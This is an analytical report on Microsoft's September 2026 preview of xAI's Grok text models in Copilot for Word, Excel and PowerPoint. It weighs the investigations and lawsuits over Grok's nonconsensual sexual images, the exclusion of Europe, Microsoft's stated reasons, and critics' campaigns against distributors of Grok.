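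A federal judge let a group of women suing xAI keep their names private because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, Law360 reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The ruling doesn't address whether xAI is liable. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that when xAI sued a Grok user in July, it was itself facing suits seeking to hold the company responsible.

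| Action | Duty at issue | On 12 September 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's investigation | Not to make or publish such images, or help others to | Apparently open, no finding | No announced change |
| Letter from 35 attorneys general | State and federal laws on the same images | An accusation, with no lawsuit yet | Two signatories had sued |
| Ofcom's investigation of X | To assess the risk of illegal content, limit it and remove it; to protect children | Open, no finding | Open, with most of the children's duties set aside |
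| European Commission's investigation of X | To assess and reduce risks from Grok on X | Open, no finding | Open, no finding |
| Private class actions | To build in safeguards, on the plaintiffs' account | Pending | No reported ruling on liability |
| Oregon's and Virginia's lawsuits | In Virginia, not to mislead consumers | Ten weeks away | Pending |

All the actions in the table except the last had been public for weeks or months by 12 September. Microsoft must have known about them, though it could have correctly said that the allegations behind them were unproven.

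### Whether these laws reach a seller of text models

If a company offered businesses only Grok's text models, the images would bring it under almost none of these laws.

The duties in the Commission's case apply to very large online platforms and search engines. Microsoft owns two such services, LinkedIn and Bing, but Word is part of neither. According to Digital Watch, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornography. An assistant that drafts memos would therefore mostly fall outside it. A text assistant that also searched the web might raise a question under the search rules, but about its search results rather than photographs altered to undress people.

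California's language on facilitating and aiding is broader, at least as written. It fits a company that supplies something xAI needs to make the images. Under the Copilot arrangement, Microsoft buys from xAI, and a paragraph in Word contributes nothing to an image on X. One could argue that Microsoft's money and endorsement help xAI in general, but that is a moral argument, and calling such help aiding and abetting would be a stretch. Consumer protection law applies to Microsoft as it does to any seller, but only for Microsoft's own statements, so Microsoft could be liable for a false claim about Grok's safety testing but not for xAI's conduct on X alone.

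The EU has also banned AI "nudification". The ban became law on 27 July 2026 and has applied since 2 December, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). It covers AI systems sold to make such content and those sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), published when negotiators reached the deal in May. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A system that outputs only text cannot make the images, but if Copilot could produce them with Grok's help, Microsoft would need adequate safeguards of its own and could not leave them to xAI.

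Other parts of the same law, the AI Act, do apply to text. Since 2 August, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties apply equally to Grok and to the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same menu.

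### Why Microsoft left Europe out

Microsoft does not appear to have given a reason for excluding Europe. In the notice Quickenden quotes, it said only that Grok would not be available to Frontier customers in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the United Kingdom "during the preview". Punto Informatico's *Grok arriva in Word, Excel e PowerPoint, ma l'Europa resta fuori* reported the exclusion two days after the announcement. It also gave no reason, and added that the exclusion applied at least for the moment.

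Nothing public shows that Microsoft excluded Europe from the preview because of the investigations there, though it may have wanted to avoid awkward attention from European regulators. The European Commission and Ofcom both had investigations open, but neither concerned Microsoft or text models, and Ofcom had said explicitly that its case did not cover xAI. The excluded area also doesn't quite match the regulators' jurisdictions, because it includes Switzerland, an EFTA member that is not subject to the Digital Services Act or to Ofcom. Microsoft launched the preview in the United States even though California was investigating xAI and 35 other attorneys general had written to xAI.

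The list of excluded countries matches data rules more closely than it matches government action against xAI. Microsoft promises European business customers that it will store and process their data within the EU Data Boundary, which consists of the EU and EFTA countries. Microsoft would have trouble keeping that promise if xAI runs Grok on its own computers outside the boundary. Britain is also outside the boundary, but its data protection law is based on the EU's and puts similar conditions on sending personal data abroad. xAI had also only just become a subprocessor, so some of the work for European customers may have been unfinished.

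Microsoft's treatment of Anthropic complicates this explanation. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio excludes Anthropic's models from the EU Data Boundary commitments, an exclusion that would be pointless if European customers could not use the models. So Microsoft was apparently willing to offer Europeans Claude without the usual promise about where their data would go, and it could have offered them Grok on the same terms. The same page restricts xAI's models to customers in the United States. Neither company's models had FedRAMP authorization, the US government's security approval for cloud services, so FedRAMP status can't explain the difference.

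The comparison shows that processing data outside Europe was not enough by itself to make Microsoft withhold a model, but not that the images were the reason it treated Grok differently. In Copilot Studio, Anthropic worked under Microsoft's contract and xAI under its own, which is a good reason to be stricter with xAI. By September that difference no longer existed in Word, but Anthropic had been a subprocessor for eight months and xAI was just starting. Copilot Studio is also a different product from Word, so Microsoft may have had other reasons for its rules there.

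The remaining explanation, ordinary preview practice, does not fully account for Europe's exclusion. The notice refers to Frontier customers in Europe, who can join the program but could not get this feature. The exclusion was therefore a decision about Grok, or about new suppliers like xAI, and not a general rule that previews skip Europe. Quickenden did think such releases usually start in the United States, and Microsoft had already started there with Grok in Copilot Studio in February. Limiting a test to fewer places also means less legal work on a feature that Microsoft might drop.

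The AI Act is the weakest explanation for Europe's exclusion from the preview. The Commission had begun enforcing it six weeks before the release, but the Act does not apply in Britain, and its transparency rules cover Claude and GPT as much as Grok.

The evidence does not establish why Microsoft excluded Europe from the preview. Microsoft may simply not have finished its data protection work on a new supplier, and it had no pressing need to offer the preview everywhere. This would explain most of the facts without a hidden motive, but it is still a guess. If Microsoft opens Grok to European customers while the Commission and Ofcom are still investigating X, the investigations are unlikely to have been the main obstacle. They will become a much more plausible explanation if Microsoft waits until both cases are closed.

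## Microsoft's case for offering Grok

Microsoft said it added Grok to Copilot because customers should be able to choose among leading models. It also said that every model goes through safety checks first, that administrators decide whether to switch Grok on, and that customers' data stays under Microsoft's contract. These arguments are about Microsoft's customers, so they will reassure buyers more than they will satisfy people who object to xAI. Microsoft gave no reason for leaving Europe out of the preview.

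### Choice among leading models

Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel* quoted Microsoft's announcement: "Our multi-model strategy gives customers access to leading AI models." Under this strategy, Microsoft offers models from several developers inside one product. It had used the same reasoning long before the scandal. When it added Claude to Copilot, Microsoft (2025) told customers they could now select their preferred model. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval* quoted a May 2025 statement that presented Grok 3 as part of an "open, diverse AI ecosystem".

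The best evidence for Microsoft's case comes from Copilot's own history. By mid-2025, customers had complained about Copilot's bugs and its poor handling of automated tasks in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. He recalled that this was "heresy" at the time, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at math in Excel and made better-looking slides. OpenAI's models later caught up, and Copilot went back to relying on them more. Parekh (2026) recounts this in the newsletter post *AI*, drawing on reporting by The Information. If developers keep overtaking one another, a customer tied to one of them will sometimes be stuck with a weaker model.

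Microsoft can also use several models together. In March 2026, it had Claude review answers from OpenAI's model in Researcher, Copilot's research tool. Microsoft said this raised the tool's score on a research benchmark by 13.8% and its cost by about 20%, according to Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore*. The improvement came from adding a second developer's model, but it did not involve Grok.

The claim that Grok is a leading model is reasonable. buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026) noted that Grok 4.6 ranked about third at its August launch on a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Christian Buckley, who writes that blog about Microsoft's workplace software, also thought Grok's live access to posts on X was useful for marketing and communications staff. It isn't clear that Grok can search X from inside Copilot.

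The argument from choice is weaker when applied to which models Microsoft offers. Microsoft's cloud had a catalog of 1,900 models when Grok joined it, so adding one more was little indication of what Microsoft thought of xAI. But Microsoft picked the models on Word's menu, which come from three developers. Google's Gemini isn't among them, though Google may not want to supply it. If Microsoft had turned xAI down, customers could still have chosen between GPT and Claude.

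There is little public evidence that customers were asking for Grok in particular. Lamanna told Axios that businesses wanted tools that could easily change models, but no named customer seems to have said publicly that it wanted Grok in Word. Buckley comes closest. He found Grok's access to X a "huge advantage" in his own work, but he also wrote that Grok carried more "trust baggage" than any other frontier model he could think of.

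Musk answered Nadella's post with "Grok available in Microsoft Copilot" and then promised the tenfold improvement in his own spreadsheets and presentations. He was advertising his product and offered no measurement to support the claim. Mullick pointed out that the release could give Grok a much wider audience at work, so xAI had plenty to gain whether or not Microsoft's customers wanted Grok.

### Testing before release

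Microsoft said that models pass safety tests and Responsible AI reviews before release. It had given a similar assurance in February, when it wrote that every model in Copilot Studio goes through "security, safety, and quality evaluations" before rollout.

Testing has held Grok back at least once. In August 2025, Microsoft was preparing to offer Grok 4 in its cloud and had a red team attack the model to find its weaknesses. An unnamed source called some of the first reports "very ugly", according to Dataconomy. Although the source is anonymous, the account fits Microsoft's decision to start with a small preview of Grok 4, and it suggests that the company was willing to delay a prominent release over bad results.

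It was unclear in September 2026 what the tests had established. News reports of the announcement gave no results for the Grok models in Copilot, so readers could not check Microsoft's assurance. The tests can also show only how a model behaves in Microsoft's software, while the images resulted from xAI's decisions about its own products, such as letting anyone on X use Grok to edit a stranger's photograph. A flawless result in Word would not show that xAI had become more careful with those products.

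### The administrator's switch

Copilot users get Grok only if an administrator turns it on, which is a good answer to many worries about Grok. An organization that dislikes xAI doesn't have to do anything to avoid it. An employer could also use the group controls that Tophhie Cloud (2026) described to limit Grok to volunteers.

In its February notice about Copilot Studio, Microsoft (2026) said Grok would be off because it came from an external provider. That reason would apply to any external provider, whatever its record, so the setting is not evidence that Microsoft was worried about the images.

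An administrator's choice may also differ from what individual employees want. Where Anthropic's models are off by default, Microsoft requires a global administrator, who has the broadest control over the organization's account, to opt in. Shintaku described the Grok setting as the same type of switch. A few people in the IT department may therefore decide for thousands of employees. They may withhold Grok from employees who want it or add it to the menus of employees who object to xAI.

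That employee can still select GPT or Claude, but most Office users leave the menu on Auto, according to Parekh. Auto uses a router, a program that sends each request to a model. Parekh writes that the router picks the cheapest model that can do the job without sacrificing quality, whereas Windows Central described Auto as picking the best one. Either way, once an administrator had enabled Grok, people could get its output without choosing it.

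How often this happens is unknown. Parekh's diagram of the router in October showed requests going to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not to Grok, so Auto may have rarely or never used it. Choosing a model from the menu may not determine whether Grok is used either, since Microsoft says some Copilot features use more than one model on the same task.

By March 2026, two months after the scandal, GitHub Copilot's free plan had already begun selecting a Grok coding model automatically. The plan is for individuals, who have no IT department to keep Grok switched off for them. GitHub Copilot is a different product with a different audience, and a coding model doesn't make pictures, but the change shows that Microsoft doesn't always require users to opt in to Grok.

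Word's opt-in for Grok may not last either, because Microsoft later turned on the other two suppliers' models by default. Topedia Blog's *Reminder* (2026) reported that European customers were exempt when Microsoft did this with Claude in January. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft is due to enable Claude for them too on 9 December, unless an administrator has disabled the setting. Microsoft has announced no such plan for Grok, but if it does the same, organizations that do nothing will have Grok turned on.

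For now, the opt-in setting mostly addresses the complaint about unwanted exposure. If a company leaves it off, employees can't use Grok in their documents, and Grok can't access the company's documents.

Letting customers leave Grok off doesn't settle whether Microsoft should do business with xAI at all. A customer who leaves it off still pays for Copilot, and Microsoft still has xAI as a supplier. At most, that customer keeps Grok's usage down, which may have some effect because Microsoft said it would consider usage before expanding Grok. The women whose photographs Grok altered have no such setting, and they might reasonably care whether a company as large as Microsoft gives xAI business, even if no office worker ever sees Grok by accident.

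### Data under Microsoft's contract

Microsoft's last argument is about confidentiality. Because xAI is now a subprocessor, Microsoft's own terms cover what people type into Grok in Word. Quintet reported Microsoft's assurance that administrators would keep control over the data xAI's models process.

By July, xAI was offering its own Grok add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. xAI says the Word add-in can search X and write drafts from a user's recent emails or from company files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Users need an xAI account and presumably accept xAI's terms. If employees were going to give Grok their company's documents anyway, the company is better off with Grok in Copilot, where Microsoft is answerable for the data, than in xAI's add-ins. Microsoft doesn't seem to have made this argument publicly, although it is probably the best practical one it had.

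Microsoft's documentation also allows it to use AI subprocessors for limited internal work, including troubleshooting and helping to build product features. Customers' data may therefore go to xAI even when no one has picked Grok from the menu. The contract still bars subprocessors from using that data for their own purposes, and customers can subscribe to notices of changes to the list of subprocessors.

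### The commercial reasons

Microsoft presented the release as a benefit to customers. Outside observers gave reasons why it might also benefit Microsoft, which are worth considering because a company can have both a sound public argument and a business motive.

The motive Microsoft has come closest to stating is to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. Lamanna said it would be dangerous to build Copilot on "model monogamy", because the product would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors". He was talking about engineers designing software around how one model behaves. Axios went further, suggesting that Microsoft wanted to show it wasn't overly reliant on OpenAI as a company. When Microsoft added Claude to Copilot, Directions on Microsoft (2025) also distinguished Microsoft's official reason from two explanations in press reports, dependence on OpenAI and better results from Claude.

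The inference is plausible, but it explains the addition of Claude better than that of Grok. By September 2026, Copilot had had a second major supplier for a year, and Microsoft was building its own models. xAI would give Microsoft another fallback and perhaps a stronger negotiating position, but the benefit would be much smaller than that of adding the first alternative to OpenAI.

Windows Central also suggested, without quoting Microsoft as saying so, that Grok could protect Copilot against outages at other suppliers. This has some support, since Buckley wrote in November that Claude had been straining under demand. But a spare model helps only if Copilot can switch to it, and for now most organizations can't use Grok or haven't turned it on. A spare model also wouldn't help when the fault is in Microsoft's own systems.

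Price is harder to assess because the September reports did not identify the version of Grok in Copilot, and the amount Microsoft pays xAI for it is not public. Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Microsoft Foundry's listed price for customers was $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Grok 4.1 Fast, while Grok 4.6 started at $2 per million input tokens, according to buckleyPLANET.

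Microsoft has a reason to look for cheaper models. It was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot, according to Parekh, and Lamanna tells his staff that Microsoft should be "the Costco of AI", after the American discount chain. Microsoft can run OpenAI's models without paying for them, so Grok can't be cheaper than those. Any savings from Grok would come mostly from using it for work that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic's Claude. No Microsoft executive appears to have given this as a reason for adding Grok.

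Microsoft may also want customers who use Grok through xAI's Excel and PowerPoint add-ins to pay Microsoft instead. xAI described the add-ins as free, but Hale found that the Excel one worked only with a paid Grok plan. Microsoft was therefore distributing a rival assistant inside its own software while customers paid xAI for it. The Excel add-in is in Microsoft's Marketplace under the publisher name SpaceXAI, and the PowerPoint one can add images to slides, according to xAI's *Introducing Grok for PowerPoint*. Using Grok in Copilot requires a Copilot license, so offering it there gives Microsoft a way to charge those customers. This motive is an inference from the timing and the prices, and nobody at Microsoft has confirmed it.

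The add-ins also slightly weaken the argument that Microsoft is giving customers more choice, because people who wanted Grok in Word could already use it there. Microsoft made Grok more convenient to use, offered a better contract and put its own name behind it.

### Silence about the images

Microsoft does not appear to have mentioned the sexual images in its announcement or in reply to reporters. It also did not mention them in its February post on Copilot Studio, although the post came out only five weeks after X had announced its new rules. Microsoft did specify in the post that the model generated only text, which may have been meant to reassure readers or just to describe the product.

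The closest thing to an acknowledgment of Grok's reputation in September concerned its tone. According to Anderson (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Brings Grok Into the Fold*, Microsoft stressed that Grok would not behave in Copilot as it does on X, and that guardrails and system prompts would remove its irreverent tone. Windows Central made the same point without attributing it to Microsoft. Even if the reassurance came from Microsoft, it addressed the easier part of Grok's reputation, since irreverent jokes are a much smaller problem than sexual images of children.

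In August 2025, before the scandal, Microsoft declined to provide a statement from a named spokesperson when reporters asked about its plans for Grok 4, according to Dataconomy. There is no sign of a similar refusal in September 2026, perhaps because few reporters asked.

Microsoft's executives have been willing to speak out about sexual content in AI. In October 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, criticized the move toward erotic chatbots and avatars. "This is very dangerous," he said, adding that "we should be making conscious decisions to avoid those kinds of things", according to Fortune (2025). He was talking about chatbots designed to be sexual. Altering photographs of people without their consent is a different and plainly worse problem, and Microsoft had eight months between the scandal and the release to comment on it. It could have told customers that it was satisfied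 with the repairs or that it had asked xAI what went wrong, but it has not said publicly that it asked.

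## The case against Microsoft, and who made it

Very few people seem to have criticized Microsoft by name for putting Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. No child-safety group, women's organization, legislator, Microsoft employee or Copilot customer appears to have publicly objected to the release because of the sexual images. There was no visible campaign, though someone may have objected on social media or inside Microsoft without the press noticing.

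Critics had, however, already made the relevant arguments against others who used or distributed Grok, including the US government, Apple and Google.

### What people said about Microsoft

News agencies were the first to connect the release with the scandal. The Spanish agency EFE reported the release on 12 September and explained that Grok was controversial because users could undress or sexualize women and minors with it. The Dominican newspaper El Día ran the report as *Microsoft integra la IA Grok de Elon Musk en Copilot* (2026), with a headline that described Microsoft as adding Grok "despite" the controversy. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color gave the same report a neutral headline in *Microsoft incorpora los modelos de inteligencia artificial Grok a Copilot* (2026), so an editor probably chose the word "despite".

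Jornal Económico's Portuguese report *Microsoft incorpora modelos de inteligência artificial Grok no Copilot* (2026) went a little further, noting that the release came during intense ethical and legal scrutiny of Grok. It mentioned a Californian lawsuit accusing xAI of knowingly profiting from digital undressing, but quoted nobody who objected to Microsoft. The reporter may have been hinting at a criticism or just giving background, but neither is an objection unless someone argues that Microsoft should have acted differently.

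The trade press had different doubts. Anderson wrote in his headline that the fit "still feels off", but his summary was about Grok's tone. In Poland, Banasiak predicted in *Microsoft znowu miesza w pakiecie Office. Wielu się to nie spodoba* that many people would dislike the change, which he presented as part of Microsoft's move away from relying on one supplier. Windows Central didn't mention the images. The February release in Copilot Studio seems to have drawn only product coverage.

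The clearest attack on Microsoft is from May 2025, before the scandal. Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Partnership With Elon Musk's Grok AI Isn't a Feature* called the partnership a liability after Microsoft announced that it would host Grok in its cloud. The columnist cited Grok's Holocaust denial and its claims about "white genocide", and argued that this was a bad time for a company to associate itself with Grok. Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure*, which covered the same launch, did mention criticism of Grok for undressing women. People were already complaining about the problem when Microsoft began selling Grok, though far less than they did the following January.

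A separate controversy about Microsoft and sexual images began in the same month as the Copilot release. Contractors who grade Copilot's answers said they routinely had to review sexually explicit prompts and uploaded pictures, including upskirt photographs, without warning (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images*). Their complaint is about what people submit to Copilot and how Microsoft treats the workers who see it, so it isn't evidence of anger about Grok.

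The quiet has some fairly mundane explanations. Microsoft released a small, text-based preview on a Saturday, and most of its customers couldn't open it. Campaigners also had a more alarming target, since the Pentagon had announced 12 days earlier that it was giving its staff Grok. They had been willing to go after companies that carried Grok, so their silence about Microsoft doesn't mean they thought only xAI could be at fault.

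### The objections at their strongest

The fullest version of the case is about the US government's use of Grok. Soon after the January scandal, J.B. Branch argued in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* that US agencies should stop using Grok until a full safety review was complete. Branch works for Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group that was campaigning for the suspension, so the essay is advocacy. He didn't apply the argument to Microsoft, but much of it applies there too.

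One objection is that the deal rewards a company that has not repaired the harm it caused. Branch argued that xAI's January restrictions were only a partial fix, and that this was itself evidence of inadequate safety standards. By September this argument had more support, because sexual deepfakes had still been on xAI's own website in June. In October the British MP Jess Asato, who had campaigned against AI pornography, sued xAI over sexualized images and an abusive video that she alleges Grok made of her. She wants xAI to delete the images and prevent Grok from generating more, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Microsoft could not have known about her suit in September, but if she is right, xAI still had not repaired the harm to at least one victim when Microsoft gave it a new market.

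Microsoft gives xAI direct access to its business customers, as *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* pointed out in 2025. That access may matter more to xAI than Microsoft's fees.

The objection is harder to sustain as a claim about consequences. Critics would have to show that money or customers from office software make the image abuse worse, or at least make xAI less willing to deal with it. Nobody has shown this, and a limited preview probably earns xAI little. Critics can instead argue that it is wrong to profit alongside a company that is harming people, regardless of the consequences. But that principle would also condemn xAI's other suppliers and customers. Microsoft is more exposed to this criticism than most of them because it expanded the relationship after the scandal, when it could have kept to its existing commitments.

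A second objection is that Microsoft's name lends Grok legitimacy. Branch wrote that when federal agencies adopt an AI system, it "gains legitimacy that extends beyond its immediate use cases". He reasoned that the government is the world's largest technology buyer, and its purchases influence what others consider acceptable. Microsoft has similar influence over office software. It put Grok on a short menu beside GPT and Claude, and within hours Musk was using the association as publicity.

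This is the best objection to the September release specifically, because it depends on the size of the audience and on Microsoft's choice of a few suppliers. It would apply even if Grok never wrote an offensive word in Excel. But it is unclear how much respectability xAI gained. The Pentagon had already adopted Grok, and nobody seems to have measured whether businesses trusted xAI more after seeing Grok in Word.

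The remaining objection is that xAI's conduct in one product is evidence about its others. The *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*, from Public Citizen and its allies, described the images as one of several "system-level failures", along with racist, antisemitic and false output. Branch emphasized that the failure was foreseeable. In February 2025 Musk had asked users to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post", and after Grok praised Hitler that summer, he acknowledged that it was "too compliant to user prompts". More than 30 organizations had also warned the White House about Grok's safety months before the scandal.

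Musk responded that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that it generates pictures only when users ask, and that people sometimes manipulate it with adversarial prompts. Branch replied that Musk had conceded the main point, because a system is not under control if people can predictably get around its safeguards.

Microsoft itself treated Grok's public behavior as a reason for caution when it limited its preview of Grok 4 after the Hitler posts. The sexual images are a weaker reason, since Grok Imagine is a different system from the models that write text. The failure to stop people from using it to undress strangers in images is little evidence of whether Grok will summarize a contract correctly. It is better evidence of how carefully xAI tests its products before release and how quickly it responds to problems, which a business customer would want to know about any supplier.

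But this objection alone doesn't show that Microsoft should have refused to work with xAI. If the worry is that Grok may also fail in Copilot, thorough testing is a reasonable answer. Microsoft says it tested the models, and the objection gives customers good reason to ask for the results.

Branch anticipated the complaint that singling out Grok is unfair because every large language model has flaws, and he replied that flaws elsewhere don't excuse crossing a clear boundary. He could have made a stronger reply by pointing out that three competing chatbots refused every similar request Reuters gave them in January. He also argued that a suspension is not a punishment and doesn't require a finding of guilt. Applied to Microsoft, this argument weakens the defense that the legal claims against xAI were unproven, because Microsoft could have waited for an independent test of the January repairs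 without deciding whether xAI had broken the law.

### The campaign against federal use

The coalition behind Branch's essay wrote to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI. More than 30 groups backed the first letter, on 28 August 2025. They called Grok ideologically biased and said it lacked safety testing, according to Axios (2025). Most of them opposed much of what President Trump was doing, but they based their appeal on his order against "woke AI", which requires AI systems to be neutral and truthful.

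Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI's Grok* shows that the coalition listed "creating nonconsensual sexual images" among Grok's failures in August 2025. Anyone selling or buying Grok that autumn had public notice of the problem.

The government expanded its use of Grok anyway when the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, agreed to make it available across the federal government. More than 20 organizations then sent a follow-up letter asking the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to suspend it, according to Public Citizen's *Follow Up Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation*. In a report by the news site Decrypt that MEXC reposted, the campaigners said they got no reply to either letter.

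The third letter, dated 2 February (Public Citizen, 2026), made the images a central complaint. Thirty organizations signed it, including Oxfam America, the Consumer Federation of America and the women's group UltraViolet. They asked OMB to suspend Grok immediately, investigate how it had passed federal checks, and disclose all safety testing and risk assessments. Their legal argument was that OMB's own guidance tells agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. OMB does not appear to have suspended Grok.

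Senators questioned the Pentagon, which had awarded xAI a $200 million contract in July 2025. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would enter the department's networks. In *Grok letter to DoD Hegseth*, Van Hollen (2026) cited reporting on the deepfakes and wrote that the government must use AI in keeping with the national interest and "standards of decency". Van Hollen also asked whether X, SpaceX or anyone else could see the department's prompts and Grok's answers.

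Elizabeth Warren followed on 16 March, after reports that the Pentagon had given Grok access to classified systems despite warnings from several agencies, including the National Security Agency. She worried that Grok's "apparent lack of adequate guardrails" could endanger military personnel and the security of those systems, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026). Her office's *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in Classified Systems* cites the Times count of sexualized images, but her main fear was that Grok would leak secrets. She asked what assurances xAI had given and whether the Pentagon had checked them.

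Hegseth does not appear to have answered either letter in public. On 31 August the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its internal portal for AI tools (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). This gave more government employees access to Grok, despite the critics' objections.

### The calls on Apple and Google

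The demands on Apple and Google were more direct, because their app stores distributed the products people were using to make the images. In January, Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked both companies to remove X and Grok until Musk addressed the problem, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office. UltraViolet made the same demand, objecting that xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers instead of taking Grok down or changing it substantially.

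The senators had a good argument against Apple in particular. Apple defends its control over which apps people can install on an iPhone by saying its reviews keep users safe. The senators wrote that leaving Grok in the store would undermine that defense with the public and in court (MacRumors, *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images*, 2026).

Neither company removed the apps, and for three months Apple appeared to have done nothing. At the start of April it was still getting appeals about "nudify" apps in general. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) described the harm to schoolchildren and cited coverage of the January demands. In mid-April, NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple told the three senators what it had privately done.

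Apple had found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines. After seeing complaints and news coverage, it contacted their developers and required a plan to improve content moderation, 9to5Mac reported. Apple rejected the first update to the Grok app because it didn't go far enough. After the next round of changes, Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok was still "out of compliance", so it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved Grok only after further changes, when it concluded that the app had "substantially improved", according to the letter as quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* counts only one rejection before the approval, but the wording of Apple's letter fits two better.

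iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* noted that neither Apple nor Google had published a reply to the senators. Apple's reply has since become public, but Google's, if it sent one, has not.

### Whether pressure from partners changes xAI

Campaigners and senators failed to persuade OMB and the Pentagon to act, and the government put no known pressure on xAI over the images. The federal campaign is therefore poor evidence of how xAI would have responded if a large customer had suspended it.

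Apple pushed for changes, and xAI changed its app. Apple's effect on X is hard to isolate because X's January restrictions followed what Kapoor called a global backlash, so Apple was one influence among many. The evidence is better for the Grok app. Apple rejected a specific version, said what would happen if the problem remained, and then received a version it considered acceptable. xAI very likely made those changes in response to Apple.

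This is limited evidence. The account comes from Apple, which had a strong incentive to describe its intervention as effective because it was writing to senators who had accused it of inaction. Apple's review also covered only the apps, and Apple has no control over xAI's own website, which was still hosting sexual deepfakes in June. The threat seems to have improved the apps, which Apple could block, without making xAI careful everywhere else.

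Microsoft's history with xAI gives little reason to think a friendly partnership is enough. Musk told Microsoft's developer conference in May 2025 that xAI would be open about its mistakes. *Microsoft strikes deal with Musk to host Grok AI* reports that xAI had just blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's statements about South Africa, and had promised to publish its system prompts, change its review procedures and set up a "24/7 monitoring team". About seven months later, X took nearly a week to comment officially on Grok's undressing of people in images. There is no sign that Microsoft made xAI's promises a condition of the deal, though, so the slow response is evidence about those promises more than about Microsoft's influence.

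Microsoft has less direct power over the images than Apple. It cannot remove Grok from iPhones or decide what the Grok account posts on X. But it can give or deny xAI access to business customers, and it still has to decide whether to expand the preview. Bloomberg Law observed in January that US government intervention was limited, which leaves companies that xAI wants to work with among the few other sources of pressure.

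Working with xAI gives Microsoft influence only if it is willing to refuse something. It could, for instance, refuse to expand Grok in Copilot until an outside group had tested xAI's image tools. Microsoft's published conditions for expansion don't include such testing. Apple's threat stayed secret for about three months, so Microsoft may also have made demands privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

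### Whether refusal would only move customers elsewhere

A defender of Microsoft can reply that refusing Grok would have accomplished nothing. Businesses that want it can buy it from xAI and use xAI's add-ins for the same office applications. By refusing, Microsoft would therefore lose some customers without taking many from xAI, and it would not help the women and children in the photographs.

The last part is probably right. Leaving Grok out of a menu in Word seems unlikely, by itself, to have made xAI fix an image generator. Apple got results by rejecting the product that had the problem and explaining what had to change.

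The claim that the customers would have gone to xAI anyway is weaker. Some cautious employers would presumably never let staff send company documents to xAI under xAI's terms. If any of them allow it because of Microsoft's contract and controls, Microsoft is bringing xAI customers that xAI would not otherwise have had.

Microsoft has also declined business that it expected competitors to take. Fortune reported that when Suleyman ruled out erotic chatbots, he added, "Other companies will build that." This shows that Microsoft doesn't always sell something just because a rival will. It doesn't settle whether Microsoft should have refused Grok, since producing erotica is different from offering another company's text model.

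The reply also leaves the objection about respectability almost untouched. Customers can get Grok from xAI, but xAI cannot supply Microsoft's endorsement.

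## Can Grok in Copilot make such images?

Grok in Copilot almost certainly can't make the kind of image that spread on X. The Grok models Microsoft offers write text, and the pictures in PowerPoint come from image generators made by OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and Microsoft. Microsoft does not appear to have made this argument in public, but it is the obvious technical reply to fears that office software now includes an undressing tool. The argument is less reassuring about Copilot as a whole, because a text model can produce harmful text and Copilot's own image tools already receive many sexual requests.

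### Text models and image generators

A text model responds to a request with words, numbers or computer code. An image generator produces a picture from a description or by altering an existing picture, and some generators can do both. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5*, for example, describes the company's own model as one that creates images from text and edits existing ones. The users who digitally undressed strangers on X started from real photographs, so they needed a generator that could alter pictures.

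People may not notice that the text model and the image generator are different, because a product can offer both in a single chat window. xAI calls both Grok, but it released its standard image generator to developers as a separate model on 28 January 2026, according to Vercel's *Grok Imagine Image*.

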